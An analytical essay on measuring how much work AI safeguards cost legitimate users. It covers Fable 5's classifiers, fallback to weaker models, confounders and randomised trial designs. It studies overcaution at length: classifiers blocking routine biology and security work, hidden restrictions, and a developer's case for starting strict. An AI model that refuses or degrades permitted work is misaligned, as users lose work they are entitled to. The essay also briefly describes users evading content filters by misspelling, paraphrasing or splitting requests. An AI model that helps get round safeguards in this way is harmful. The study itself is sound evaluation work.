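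Anthropic could estimate this from its own records. It knows which organisations had zero retention before June, how much they used earlier models, and how much they used Fable 5 once the exemption gave them access. Comparing them with similar organisations that never had zero retention would help separate the effect of the exemption from the appeal of Fable 5.1, which was released on the same day. The result would be one of the few direct measurements of *a*, the work that a safeguard keeps users from bringing to a model.

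### What complaints can establish

One credible report is enough to show that a type of failure exists. The protein question, for example, showed that the launch classifier could flag a question from a school textbook. Reports can also reveal failures the developer did not think to measure, or show that a known failure affects people outside the expected group. Reports are most useful when they include the exact request, the model, the software and the date, because someone else can then try to reproduce the problem.

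Complaints can't show how often a failure happens, because nobody knows how many users had the same problem and said nothing. Five hundred forum complaints could mean that 50,000 users had the problem, if one in a hundred of them posted, or only 1,000, if half did. The number of users who had no trouble is also unknown, since they seldom write to say so.

The volume of complaints is also a poor guide to the amount of lost work. AI researchers with large audiences got the hidden safeguard changed within two days, though Anthropic had expected it to affect only 0.03% of traffic. Biology users waited 59 days for the first announced loosening, though Anthropic had blocked almost all biology queries. The second change took longer partly because Anthropic had to retrain a classifier, whereas it could reuse its existing fallback for the first. Still, ranking the two problems by public outrage would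 probably have put them in the wrong order. Banks may have complained mostly in private meetings, where outsiders couldn't count the complaints.

Anthropic's Clio tool, which analyses conversations in aggregate to protect privacy, could supply the missing denominator. Before launch, Anthropic used it to track the model's apparent mood in 40,000 conversations per model from claude.ai and the same number from Claude Code. It found a negative mood in 2.1% of the claude.ai conversations and attributed 28.8% of these, or about 0.6% of all the claude.ai conversations, to users' criticism of failed responses. The same method could measure how often users complain to the model about a block or a fallback, by product and week, though it would miss users who leave without complaining.

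### The price of a switch in mid-task

Once complaints have identified a type of failure, a controlled test can measure its effect. A switch to a weaker model in the middle of a job is a good example, and the Fable 5 system card contains a usable comparison. Anthropic ran 89 coding tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 five times each, with these results:

| Model | Score | Attempts that fell back to Opus 4.8 |
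|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% | Not reported |
| Fable 5, with production safeguards | 84.3% | 20.9% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 82.7% | Not applicable |

The 3.7-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is an estimate of f × L for this test. Anthropic also reports f, which is 20.9% (93 of the 445 attempts fell back). Dividing 3.7 by 20.9 gives an L of about 0.18 of a task, so roughly one in six of the attempts that fell back turned from a success into a failure.

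The loss of sixteen attempts is larger than the difference between the models would suggest. If Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 had each matched their average success rates on the 93 diverted attempts, the loss would have been about five. Opus may do worse when it takes over a half-finished task than when it starts one. The classifiers may also flag the tasks on which Mythos 5 has the largest lead. But with 445 attempts per model, a gap of this size could also be partly or wholly due to chance.

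On SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from ordinary software projects, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. Programmers who complained of constant fallbacks and those who noticed none could therefore both have been right about their own work. These results predate the July classifier, which presumably widened the gap between the two models on some kinds of coding.

### The argument for starting strict

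Anthropic defends its launch settings by arguing that the realistic alternative was a later release. It wrote in its August post that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". A very broad classifier let people use Fable 5 for everything it didn't block while research on a narrower one continued.

The helpfulness cost is measured against an unrestricted version, but Anthropic was not willing to offer one to the public, so this argument compares the early release with a delay instead. Under a delay, everyone would have kept using Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model for all their work. With an early release and fallback, flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, so a flagged user is worse off than under a delay only by the trouble the flag causes.

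That trade is good for most users. Suppose Fable 5 saves ten minutes on each unflagged task compared with Opus 4.8, and each flag wastes five minutes compared with using Opus from the start. Over 100 tasks, someone with five flagged gains 950 minutes and loses 25. A biologist with 80 flagged gains 200 minutes and loses 400, so she would have been better off with the delay. She can avoid most of the loss by choosing Opus for her biology questions, if she can predict which ones the classifier will flag.

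The argument is weaker where there is no fallback, as with API customers who haven't set one up. It also doesn't cover the retention rule, which kept some organisations out altogether, and it assumes early and late release were the only options. Anthropic could have opened trusted access for biologists on the first day instead of promising it for the following weeks, although vetting them takes staff who may have been busy with the classifiers. Before launch, the company had moved people from other teams to double the number working on cybersecurity safeguards.

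Outsiders can't check how long the delay would have been. The narrower biology classifier arrived 59 days after launch, which fits "weeks or months", but Anthropic might have finished it sooner if the release had depended on it. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to launch early. Goldman notes that it had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch.

Anthropic chose the hidden safeguard for the same reason, and also for speed. Users can plan around an overly broad restriction if they can see it, for example by sending some work to another model. They can't do this when the restriction is hidden, so its speed mainly benefits people whose work it doesn't affect.

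Developers can justify a strict setting as better than a delayed release only until the delayed release would have happened. After that, they have to justify the remaining restrictions by the harm they prevent. Anthropic removed most of the restriction on everyday health questions at about that point, but did not do the same for professional biology. The case for the biology blocks now depends on how dangerous the blocked help would be and how quickly legitimate researchers can get trusted access.

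## Confounders in measuring the cost

A company may find that its flagged sessions take twice as long as its other sessions and still not know how much of the extra time the safeguard caused. The flagged sessions might have taken longer anyway, perhaps because the work was harder. A confounder is a factor, such as task difficulty, that affects both the chance of a flag and the outcome of the work. Changes in how people use the model and mistakes in labelling requests can distort an estimate just as badly, though not all are confounders in the strict sense.

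### Flagged tasks differ from the rest

Classifiers flag tasks by subject, and some subjects are harder than others. Comparing flagged tasks with unflagged ones therefore overstates the loss from the safeguard if the flagged tasks are harder, and understates it if they are easier. The diverted tasks in Agents' Last Exam posed this problem.

The flagged tasks can be easy. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues tested Fable 5 before Anthropic narrowed the model's biology classifier (*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, 2026). Fable 5 refused 222 of 1,273 questions on MedQA, which resembles the US medical licensing exam. Basic science made up 92.3% of the refused questions and 45.1% of the answered ones. Fable 5 also answered 36 questions incorrectly. All three comparison models correctly answered 215 of these 258 refused or missed questions, so they all got at least 179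 of the 222 refused questions right.

Fable 5 scored 96.6% on the questions it answered, and the team concludes that it matches or beats the other models on those questions. But the other models' scores include the questions that Fable 5 refused. Opus 4.8 scored 95.0% on the full set, so it scored between 93.9% and 98.0% on the 1,051 questions that Fable 5 answered, and may have outscored Fable 5 on them.

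One remedy is matching, as in Kireyev's comparison of near-identical prompts. In one sample, ten conversations contain the same request for a cartoon episode, which the model refused nine times and answered once.

Matching works only if the records contain everything that affects both the flag and the outcome. Kireyev tested how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect refusals to overturn the results. In six of the 13 main samples, it would have to more than triple the odds of refusal. Matching also requires that similar requests sometimes get through. Llama 2 refused 68% of the risky prompts in its sample, and its refusals were so predictable that Kireyev left it out of the main results. Okonkwo and colleagues found that Fable 5 refused 99.4% of the questions in RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis. In one part of the test, though, it answered two of three cases of Marfan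 syndrome and refused the third. Matching can estimate the loss on borderline requests like these, but not on subjects that a safeguard always blocks.

### Users adapt and the flag rate falls

People change their behaviour once they know what triggers a safeguard. On its help page, Anthropic tells users that editing a message before retrying often helps. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) describes users of OpenAI's video app Sora misspelling or paraphrasing words they believed the filter would catch. Others split a job into smaller requests. If someone splits one blocked request into five and the safeguard flags only one of them, the flag rate for that job drops from 100% to 20%, but the job is still held up.

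Some users move their work to another model. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, by the cloud storage company Box, advises security teams to send their work straight to Opus 4.8 to avoid a switch in the middle of a task, and to track their fallback rate as evidence for requesting trusted access later. A team that sends its work straight to Opus 4.8 will record few fallbacks, because that work never falls back from Fable 5. Some customers may leave altogether. In Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

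When users adapt to a safeguard by using the model less, the safeguard's cost looks smaller than it is. Suppose a research institute has 1,000 tasks a week, 100 of them in biology, and a safeguard flags 40% of the biology tasks and nothing else. Fable 5 completes 90% of the biology tasks it is allowed to do, the fallback model completes 60% of the flagged ones, and researchers working without a model complete 50% in the same time. After some weeks of interruptions, the researchers responsible for half the biology tasks start doing them without a model.

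| Per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks sent to the model | 1,000 | 950 |
| Biology tasks sent to the model | 100 | 50 |
| Flags | 40 | 20 |
| Flag rate | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Biology tasks completed with the model | 78 | 39 |
| Biology tasks completed without it | 0 | 25 |
| All biology tasks completed | 78 | 64 |

The flag rate roughly halves, while completed biology work falls from 78 tasks a week to 64. The institute would have completed 90 without the safeguard, so the weekly loss has risen from 12 tasks to 26. Flags account for six of those 26 (f × L), and abandoned use of the model accounts for the other 20 (the term a).

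The remedy is to follow users instead of sessions. At the start, the evaluator lists everyone who uses the model, then counts all their relevant work from that point on, whichever tool they use. The evaluator can also compare each person with themselves over time, which removes the effect of stable differences in skill or role. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) did this for 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks.

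Following the same people over time doesn't remove differences between weeks. Heilman and colleagues worried that engineers use an AI tool most in the weeks when they work hardest, so they adjusted for time spent coding and in the browser. Flags have the same problem, because a busy week produces both more flags and more finished tasks, which can make flags look harmless or even useful. But adjusting for hours worked is risky when measuring a safeguard's cost. If a block forces an engineer to write code by hand, the extra hours are part of that cost, and the adjustment would remove them.

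The analysis also has to account for repeated use by the same people, because a few thousand conversations from persistent users contain much less information than the same number from separate people. In Kireyev's GPT-3.5 sample, a refusal seemed to raise the chance of another message by 8.2 percentage points. Treating all conversations as independent gives a 95% interval of 6.0 to 10.3 points, but grouping them by user widens it to −5.9 to 22.2 points. When Kireyev matched conversations only between different users, the estimate fell to 1.9 points.

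### Models, prices and safeguards change together

The same person doing the same work can get different results in June and September because the product has changed. On 24 July, biology requests blocked on Fable 5 began going to the new Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the new model did better on all of Anthropic's life sciences tests, by 10.2 percentage points on organic chemistry and 7.7 on one kind of protein task, at the same price. Users therefore probably lost less from each flagged request even before Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier two weeks later.

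The two changes also interact. In a hypothetical example, Fable 5 would complete 80% of a laboratory's tasks, Opus 5 70% and Opus 4.8 60%, and the classifier update cuts the share of tasks flagged from 50% to 10%.

| Loss in completed tasks | Fallback to Opus 4.8 | Fallback to Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, 50% flagged | 10 points | 5 points |
| New classifier, 10% flagged | 2 points | 1 point |

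Someone comparing June with September would see that the loss fell by nine points and might attribute the whole drop to the classifier update. But the update reduces the loss by eight points with the old fallback model and by only four with the new one. A developer can measure these effects by running the same stored requests through all four combinations of old and new classifier and fallback model.

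The Opus 5 launch could also have reduced flags without any change to Fable 5's classifiers. Anthropic expected Opus 5's cybersecurity classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. If half of the security work that caused 100 flags on Fable 5 moved to Opus 5, the total would fall to about 58. On the same day, Anthropic introduced automatic fallback on the API in beta, which can turn a refusal into an answer without changing the number of flags.

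The September release combined even more changes. Axios reports that, along with Fable 5.1 and its looser safeguards, Anthropic introduced a 75% price cut for reusing text that Claude had already processed. This makes long agent jobs cheaper, so customers may run longer sessions, which have more chances of being flagged.

Sometimes the records don't allow researchers to separate the changes. He et al. had to treat the adoption of two coding tools as a single event because developers had mostly used Cursor before the company's order to double output and Claude Code after it.

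### Difference-in-differences

A comparison group can remove changes that affect everyone. In a difference-in-differences analysis, the evaluator measures how much an outcome changed for people affected by a new safeguard and subtracts the change over the same period for people who weren't affected:

effect = (after − before, affected group) − (after − before, comparison group)

Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own apps and developer platform on 6 August, with Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry to follow. Customers still waiting for the update could therefore serve as a comparison group. Suppose the share of biology tasks completed rose from 60% to 72% among customers on Anthropic's platform, and from 58% to 63% among Bedrock customers still waiting. The estimated effect of the update would be 12 − 5, or 7 percentage points. The other five points might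 reflect something the groups shared, such as growing skill at wording questions.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. Evaluators can check whether the groups changed by the same amount in earlier weeks, but that doesn't prove they would have continued to. The result would be wrong if Bedrock had an outage that month, or if the most frustrated biologists moved to Anthropic's platform to get the update sooner.

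Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, applied the method to Fable 5's 19-day suspension. For developers, the suspension resembled a safeguard that flags everything, because most Fable 5 users fell back on Opus 4.8. Hua followed 297 developers whose pull requests on GitHub had named Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. The outcome was whether a pull request was merged, or accepted into the project, within seven days:

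Y = α + γ + β₀P₀ + β₁P₁ + β₃P₃ + error

Here α is a constant for each developer, and γ is a constant for each calendar day. The terms P₀, P₁ and P₃ mark the Fable 5 users' pull requests from before the model's release, from its first three days, and from the two weeks after its return. The suspension period is the baseline, so the average of β₁ and β₃ estimates the effect of having Fable 5. Hua found a gain of 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

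The coefficient β₀ is a check on whether the trends were parallel. Nobody had Fable 5 before the release or during the suspension, so β₀ should be close to zero if they were. The estimate was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to 1.1, which is compatible with zero but also with a drift larger than the effect Hua was looking for.

The weeks after the suspension are hard to interpret because other things changed at around the same time. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 the day before Fable 5 returned, subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and Fable 5 came back with its stricter cybersecurity classifier. Only 26.9% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5 after its return, down from 82.3% at first. Adjusting for this partial use raises the estimate to 2.7 points per pull request that used the model, with an interval from −2.6 to 8.0.

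Hua's result doesn't show that fallback is harmless for programmers. More than nine in ten pull requests from the developers in the study were already being merged within a week, and in a sample from the study, the developers themselves had merged 95%. A developer who is delayed for an afternoon by a weaker model can still merge the work the same day. A study of a safeguard needs an outcome that a delay of a few hours would change, such as hours per finished task.

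### When one user's safeguard affects another

All of these comparisons assume that one person's safeguard doesn't affect another person's results. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. Hua considers the possibility that the Fable 5 users who moved to Opus 4.8 made that model slower for everybody. A slowdown shared by both groups would cancel out of the estimate. That is appropriate for comparing the two models, but the estimate would then understate the suspension's total harm to users.

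Colleagues can affect each other's results more directly. Suppose a company turns on a safeguard for half its engineers, and a blocked engineer asks a colleague in the other half to run the request. The blocked engineer finishes the task, but the colleague loses an hour. The safeguard then looks less harmful than it is, because the group with the safeguard does better than it would have without the help, and the comparison group does worse.

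Comparing whole teams or companies keeps most of these favours within one group, but it requires many more people because colleagues who share projects are not independent cases. Some effects still spread between groups. The Sora users, for example, developed a shared vocabulary for getting past the filter, so a newcomer could learn to avoid flags before getting one.

### Attackers and testers in the traffic

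Some flags are correct, so treating the whole flag rate as a false positive rate overstates the harm to legitimate users. For example, a classifier might flag 100 of 100,000 requests, of which 40 come from attackers, 30 from people testing the safeguards, and 30 from ordinary users. The flag rate is then 0.1%, but flagged requests from ordinary users make up only 0.03% of traffic.

A few testers can generate many flags. Okonkwo and colleagues collected 1,945 refusals in their main test runs. At the rate Anthropic reported for its weapons classifiers, 0.05% of queries, it would take almost four million queries to produce as many. The researchers' work is legitimate, but their questions show little about how often a hospital would get a flag.

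Developers can reduce the distortion by reporting flags per user as well as per request and by separating known test accounts from customers. They should be more careful about removing from the data everyone who tries to get around a safeguard. In a survey for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), one person who had done so was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misread the request. A legitimate user who rewords a mistakenly blocked request several times can look like an attacker in the logs. Excluding such users would remove some of the people the safeguard hinders most and make the measured cost too low.

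### Errors in judging what was legitimate

Separating attackers from everyone else requires judging each request, and that judgment can be wrong. A policy may classify routine virology as dangerous, and a model may flag a harmless request because of its wording. A human reviewer may recognise a harmless technique but can't tell from the text whether the user had permission to try it on the target network.

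The false positive rate also depends on how it is defined. If a developer deliberately widens its safety margin, the rate rises under the definition in Anthropic's August post, which includes deliberate blocks, but stays the same under the narrower definition in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1.

When real misuse is rare, even a small grading error makes a safeguard look much more accurate than it is. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 requests, of which 20 are misuse and 980 are legitimate. The true false positive rate among flagged requests is 98%. A grader recognises all 20 cases of misuse but also mistakes some legitimate requests for misuse:

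| Legitimate requests the grader mistakes for misuse | Requests it labels as misuse | Estimated false positive rate among flagged requests | Flags per apparent case of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 98.0% | 50 |
| 1% | 30 | 97.0% | 34 |
| 5% | 69 | 93.1% | 14 |
| 20% | 216 | 78.4% | 5 |

A 5% error lowers the estimated share of flags that are false by only five points, but it makes the classifier seem to catch more than three times as much misuse as it does. A manager who believes one flag in 14 stops an attack may accept a burden on users that would seem excessive if the manager knew the true figure was one in 50.

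A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the grader's known error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) both apply it to language models that grade other models' output:

true share = (measured share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In this example, the share is the fraction of flagged requests that are misuse. The grader correctly identifies a fraction q₁ of the misuse and a fraction q₀ of the legitimate requests. In the 5% row, q₁ is 1 and q₀ is 0.95, so the correction gives (0.069 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.95 = 2%, which is the true share.

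Small errors in the estimate of q₀ change the correction substantially. An estimate of 0.94 gives a corrected misuse share of 1%, while 0.96 gives 3%. Measuring q₀ to within one percentage point would take expert labels on about 1,800 legitimate requests, more than the classifier flagged. It would be easier for experts to read every flagged request, if privacy rules allow it.

The labelled examples also have to resemble the requests the evaluator wants to grade. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that reusing a grader's error rates for a different model assumes those rates stay the same. They seem unlikely to stay the same if experts check the grader on ordinary traffic and the developer uses it on flagged traffic, where even legitimate requests tend to look suspicious. The paper also notes that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because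 its denominator is then close to zero.

A grader that misses most problems can make a safeguard's burden on legitimate users look too small. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model that checked the work of customer-transaction agents and recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. On one set of conversations, it reported no defects at all. The paper concludes that a zero from such a grader puts no upper limit on the true defect rate unless people also check some of the conversations. The same would apply to a grader that finds no mistaken blocks.

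### Other reasons for retries and repairs

Even with perfect labels, an evaluator wouldn't know why someone repeated a request or had to fix the result. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* compared replies that drew negative feedback with those that drew positive feedback and a random sample. Refusals were about equally common in all three groups. An evaluator who blamed safeguards for every complaint or retry would greatly overstate their cost.

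Vague requests are a confounder because they can cause both flags and retries. "Check this server for holes" doesn't show a classifier that the user owns the server, and it gives the model too little detail to do the job well, so the user would probably have to retry even without a safeguard. If users retry 40% of flagged requests and 30% of equally vague unflagged ones, the safeguard accounts for only about 10 points of the 40% rate. Comparing requests of similar clarity helps, as does asking a sample of users why they retried.

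Growth in AI-written code can make a safeguard seem to cause rework. In the study by He and colleagues, developers' output rose from 21 to 44 pull requests a month. If 5% of pull requests always need a fix, each developer goes from about one fix a month to two. A safeguard introduced during that period would seem to have doubled rework, even though the share of pull requests needing a fix stayed at 5%.

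Using the rate instead of the count solves that problem but doesn't correct for hurried reviews. If a safeguard sends some work to a weaker model while reviewers are overloaded, they may miss the extra faults, which would then be absent from the figures. To detect them, the company could have reviewers spend a fixed amount of time on each change in a random sample from flagged and unflagged sessions, without telling them which is which.

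## What a trustworthy measurement protocol requires

An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by deciding what to measure before collecting any data and by randomly assigning who gets the safeguard, as medical researchers do in drug trials. Random assignment is harder with AI safeguards, because switching one off at random could let the wrong person get dangerous help.

### Deciding what counts before the trial

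The evaluator first has to define whose work counts as legitimate. A usable definition might be "everyone at these 40 software companies who used Claude for work in May, on tasks their employer had authorised". A list drawn up in May still includes people who stop using Claude in June. The definition should also rest on facts that someone can check outside the conversation, such as a client's written permission for a penetration test.

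The safeguard needs an equally exact description. "Fable 5's safeguards" could mean several classifiers, the fallback rules, the retention rule or all of these. An evaluator might test only the cybersecurity classifier, at its current threshold, with fallback to Opus 4.8. The description also has to specify what the comparison group gets, whether that is no classifier or, as in Mercor's test, an older one.

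Next come the outcomes and their units. For a trial on programming work, the definitions might look like this:

| Outcome | Definition fixed in advance |
|---|---|
| Completion | The work passes a check that the user wrote before starting, within five working days and with any tool |
| Time | Working hours from the first request until the work passes, with unfinished tasks counted as 40 hours |
| Re-prompts | Messages that repeat or reword an earlier request, counted in both groups |
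| Rework | Unplanned fixes to the delivered work within 60 days |
| Abandonment | Tasks on the user's original list that the user drops or does without the model |

Without the 40-hour rule, a safeguard that made people give up on their longest tasks could seem to speed up work, because the tasks they still finished would be shorter on average.

The evaluator should also name one main outcome and publish the choice before the trial starts, because a developer who chooses the headline result afterwards can nearly always find a flattering one. Even if a safeguard had no effect, there would be a 23% chance that at least one of the five results was statistically significant at the 5% level, assuming the results were independent (1 − 0.95^5).

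### Logging flags, delays and fallbacks

Each time a safeguard acts, the log needs to record the time, the task, the safeguard's version and score, and what the user saw. For a pause, it should also record the length in seconds. For a fallback, it should also record which model produced each later answer, since one flag can divert many requests.

The classifier should keep scoring requests in the group without the safeguard, as it would in a shadow deployment. Otherwise the evaluator knows which tasks the classifier flagged in the group with the safeguard, but can't tell which tasks in the other group to compare them with.

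Most of this doesn't require storing any text. An entry such as "task 4,017, cybersecurity classifier, 14:02, fallback to Opus 4.8" reveals little about a bank's work, and the bank can match the task number to its own record of whether the work was finished. A customer with zero data retention could therefore take part in the trial, though experts would need the customer's help to check flags for mistakes.

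### Randomising users or flags

The simplest trial switches the safeguard on for a random half of users and compares all their sessions with everyone else's. Suppose the safeguard flags 5% of sessions, and flagging cuts their completion rate from 80% to 60%. The other 95% still have a completion rate of 80%, so the overall rate with the safeguard is 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 60, or 79%. The trial therefore has to detect a difference of one percentage point.

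The number of sessions needed in each group, or arm, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size (80% power). For completion rates of 80% and 79%, the formula gives about 25,600 sessions per arm.

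The other design leaves the safeguard on for everyone. When the safeguard flags a session, a random draw decides whether the block takes effect or the stronger model answers as if there had been no flag. The trial then compares 80% with 60%, which takes about 80 flagged sessions per arm. At a flag rate of 5%, the evaluator would need about 3,200 sessions of ordinary use to get 160 flagged ones, compared with 51,200 sessions in the first design.

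The first design needs so many sessions because 95% of them contain no flag and only add noise. They shrink the difference by a factor of 20, and the required sample grows with roughly the square of that factor. Smaller losses, which are likely with a good fallback model, widen the gap between the designs further:

| Completion rate on flagged sessions, without and with the block | Flagged sessions per arm | Sessions per arm if the trial compares all sessions |
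|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | About 80 | About 25,600 |
| 80% and 70% | About 290 | About 101,000 |
| 80% and 75% | About 1,090 | About 404,000 |

Eighty flagged sessions per arm are enough to detect a 20-point loss but not to measure it precisely. The 95% interval would run from about 6 to 34 points. Narrowing it to 5 points either side of the estimate takes about 615 flagged sessions per arm.

These figures also treat every session as independent. In practice, the draw should happen once per user and apply to all of that user's later flags, because someone whom the system blocks on Monday and lets through on Tuesday will learn to resend everything. Sessions from the same user tend to resemble one another, and the sample has to grow by a factor of

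1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of flagged sessions per user and ρ is how alike one user's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With four flagged sessions per user and a ρ of 0.3, the factor is 1.9. The trial then needs about 150 flagged sessions per arm, from 38 users.

Randomising at the flag measures L, the loss per flag, and the log supplies f. This design can't measure the overhead on unflagged tasks or the work that users no longer bring, because both groups have the same safeguard until they are randomised. A biologist who has stopped asking Fable about biology, for example, never gets randomised. Measuring her loss requires a longer trial that switches the safeguard on or off for whole teams and tracks all the work on their original lists. This is practical in jobs with many flags. If the safeguard flags 40% of sessions, detecting the resulting drop from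 80% to 72% would take about 440 sessions per arm, before any adjustment for teams.

Participants should know about the trial and agree to it. A secret experiment on paying customers would be hard to defend after the reaction to Fable 5's hidden safeguard in June.

### Judging the work and reporting the loss

Experts in the relevant field should judge the finished work without knowing which arm of the study it came from. They should see only that work, with model names and fallback notices removed, rather than the full record that Dai and Wang's reviewers read. Blinding the users is harder because a visible fallback notice is part of the safeguard being tested.

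Expert review at this scale takes a modest 160 hours if two experts each spend half an hour on each of 160 pieces of work. A separate panel can decide whether each original request was legitimate, again without knowing whether the classifier had flagged it.

An average alone would hide most of the harm. Suppose a safeguard lowers the completion rate by 16 points for 50 security engineers and by 0.2 points for their 950 colleagues. The average loss is about one point, far below what the engineers experience. The published result should give the loss for each field, the share of users who were flagged at least once, and the loss among the worst-affected 5%. Reporting results by field requires larger trials because each field needs its own 80 flagged sessions per arm, or 960 sessions in total for six fields and two arms.

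Each figure also needs an uncertainty interval and a record of the trial's dates and the model, classifier version, fallback model and harness it used. A trial of Fable 5's biology safeguards that ran through July and August 2026 would have averaged over two classifiers and two fallback models, so its result would not have described any single configuration available to users.

### Avoiding dangerous answers

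The main objection to randomising at the flag is that the stronger model answers half of the requests a safeguard would have stopped. If 2% of flags are real misuse, lifting 80 blocks has about an 80% chance of helping at least one attacker. That hardly matters if the classifier mostly flags questions about protein. For requests about making a pathogen spread more easily, a single answer could do serious harm, and a better estimate of lost working hours wouldn't justify that risk.

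Developers can reduce the risk of helping an attacker by running the trial only among vetted users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot that checks users' identities before giving them enhanced cybersecurity capabilities, and says that restrictions have "historically created friction for good-faith work". OpenAI could admit approved applicants in random order over four weeks, with their consent, and compare those admitted with those still waiting. If only one flag in 10,000 from vetted users were misuse, the chance of helping an attacker by lifting 80 blocks would fall to 0.8%. But the result would apply to professionals who can pass an identity check. A student or the volunteer maintainer of a small software project might lose more from each flag, with no colleague to ask for help.

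Another option is to exclude the most severe categories from the trial and randomly lift blocks only in others, such as vulnerability research. The evaluator then can't estimate the loss to virologists and should report it as unknown. Suppose 30% of flags fall in excluded categories, and the trial finds a 20-point loss in task completion on the rest. If users would complete 80% of the excluded tasks without the safeguard, the average loss per flag is between 14 points (if blocking doesn't reduce completion of those tasks) and 38 points (if blocked users complete none of them).

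*Replaying requests offline* can cover the severe categories too, because no user receives the answers. Evaluators run each stored request on both the stronger model and the fallback model in a closed environment, and cleared experts compare the results. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale that would suit this comparison. It grades answers to harmful requests from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model gives without safeguards. If the fallback model averaged 0.7 on legitimate requests, a flag would lose the user 30% of the answer's value on average. As with the students' requests from the cyber-defence competition, however, a replay can't show what the user would have done next. Replaying an agent's job also requires a copy of the files and tools it was using. The method leaves out customers with zero retention,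 because their requests aren't stored.

*Comparing Fable and Mythos inside trusted-access organisations* comes closest to the ideal trial. Because the two models share their weights, a difference in results between teams randomly assigned to one or the other would come from the safeguards. Anthropic has already compared the models on Terminal-Bench, and a trial would repeat the comparison on the organisations' own work. However, few organisations have Mythos, and those that do are unlikely to resemble a hospital or a ten-person start-up. Mythos also keeps some safeguards, so the comparison would miss any loss they cause.

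A fifth design, the staggered release, adds no risk beyond what the developer has already accepted. When Anthropic decided in August to loosen the biology classifier, it could have given the new version to a random half of accounts a week before the rest. Every request that got through during that week would have got through a week later anyway. A staggered release measures only the effect of the change, and a week is too short for people who had given up to return. But developers change their safeguards often, and they could run a small trial with each change for little extra effort.

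Because these designs leave out different people, researchers can check their results against one another. If a replay and a trial among vetted users showed similar losses on cybersecurity flags, researchers would have more reason to trust a replay on virology, where no developer is likely to allow a live trial. If the results differed, the difference would suggest how much users' reactions matter.

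### Who should run the trial

The protocol needs both the developer and the customer, because only the developer can switch a safeguard off and see every flag, and only the customer knows whether the work was finished and whether someone had to repair it later. The developer wants the loss to users to look small, and a frustrated customer may want it to look large, so an outside evaluator should hold the random assignments, receive data from both, and do the analysis.

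The evaluator would need:

- the log of flags and scores for both arms
- a sample of flagged and unflagged requests, with the customers' permission
- the model with and without the safeguard, for replays
- a dated list of changes to the model, the classifiers and the fallback rules
- the customers' records of finished, repaired and abandoned work
- the right to publish the main results without the developer's approval

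The last item is the hardest to get, as METR's work with Anthropic shows. METR examined the company three times in the autumn of 2026, on different terms each time. METR (2026) checked Mythos 5.1 before its release and drafted a summary that Anthropic could then edit. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. METR had better terms for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

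| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Check on Mythos 5.1, September | Scores and answers from Anthropic, an interview, and ten business days of API access | Could review and edit it |
| Review of a chapter on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research speed, November | About 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

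The November assessment is a useful precedent because access to internal data changed the conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report, which expressed less certainty, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A published flag rate could likewise be accurate but misleading, and an outsider would need the underlying records to find out.

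The assessment also shows how redactions can make a published review harder to verify. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors speed up their own work. METR published its overall conclusions and described what was missing, but readers can't check how it got from the evidence to those conclusions.

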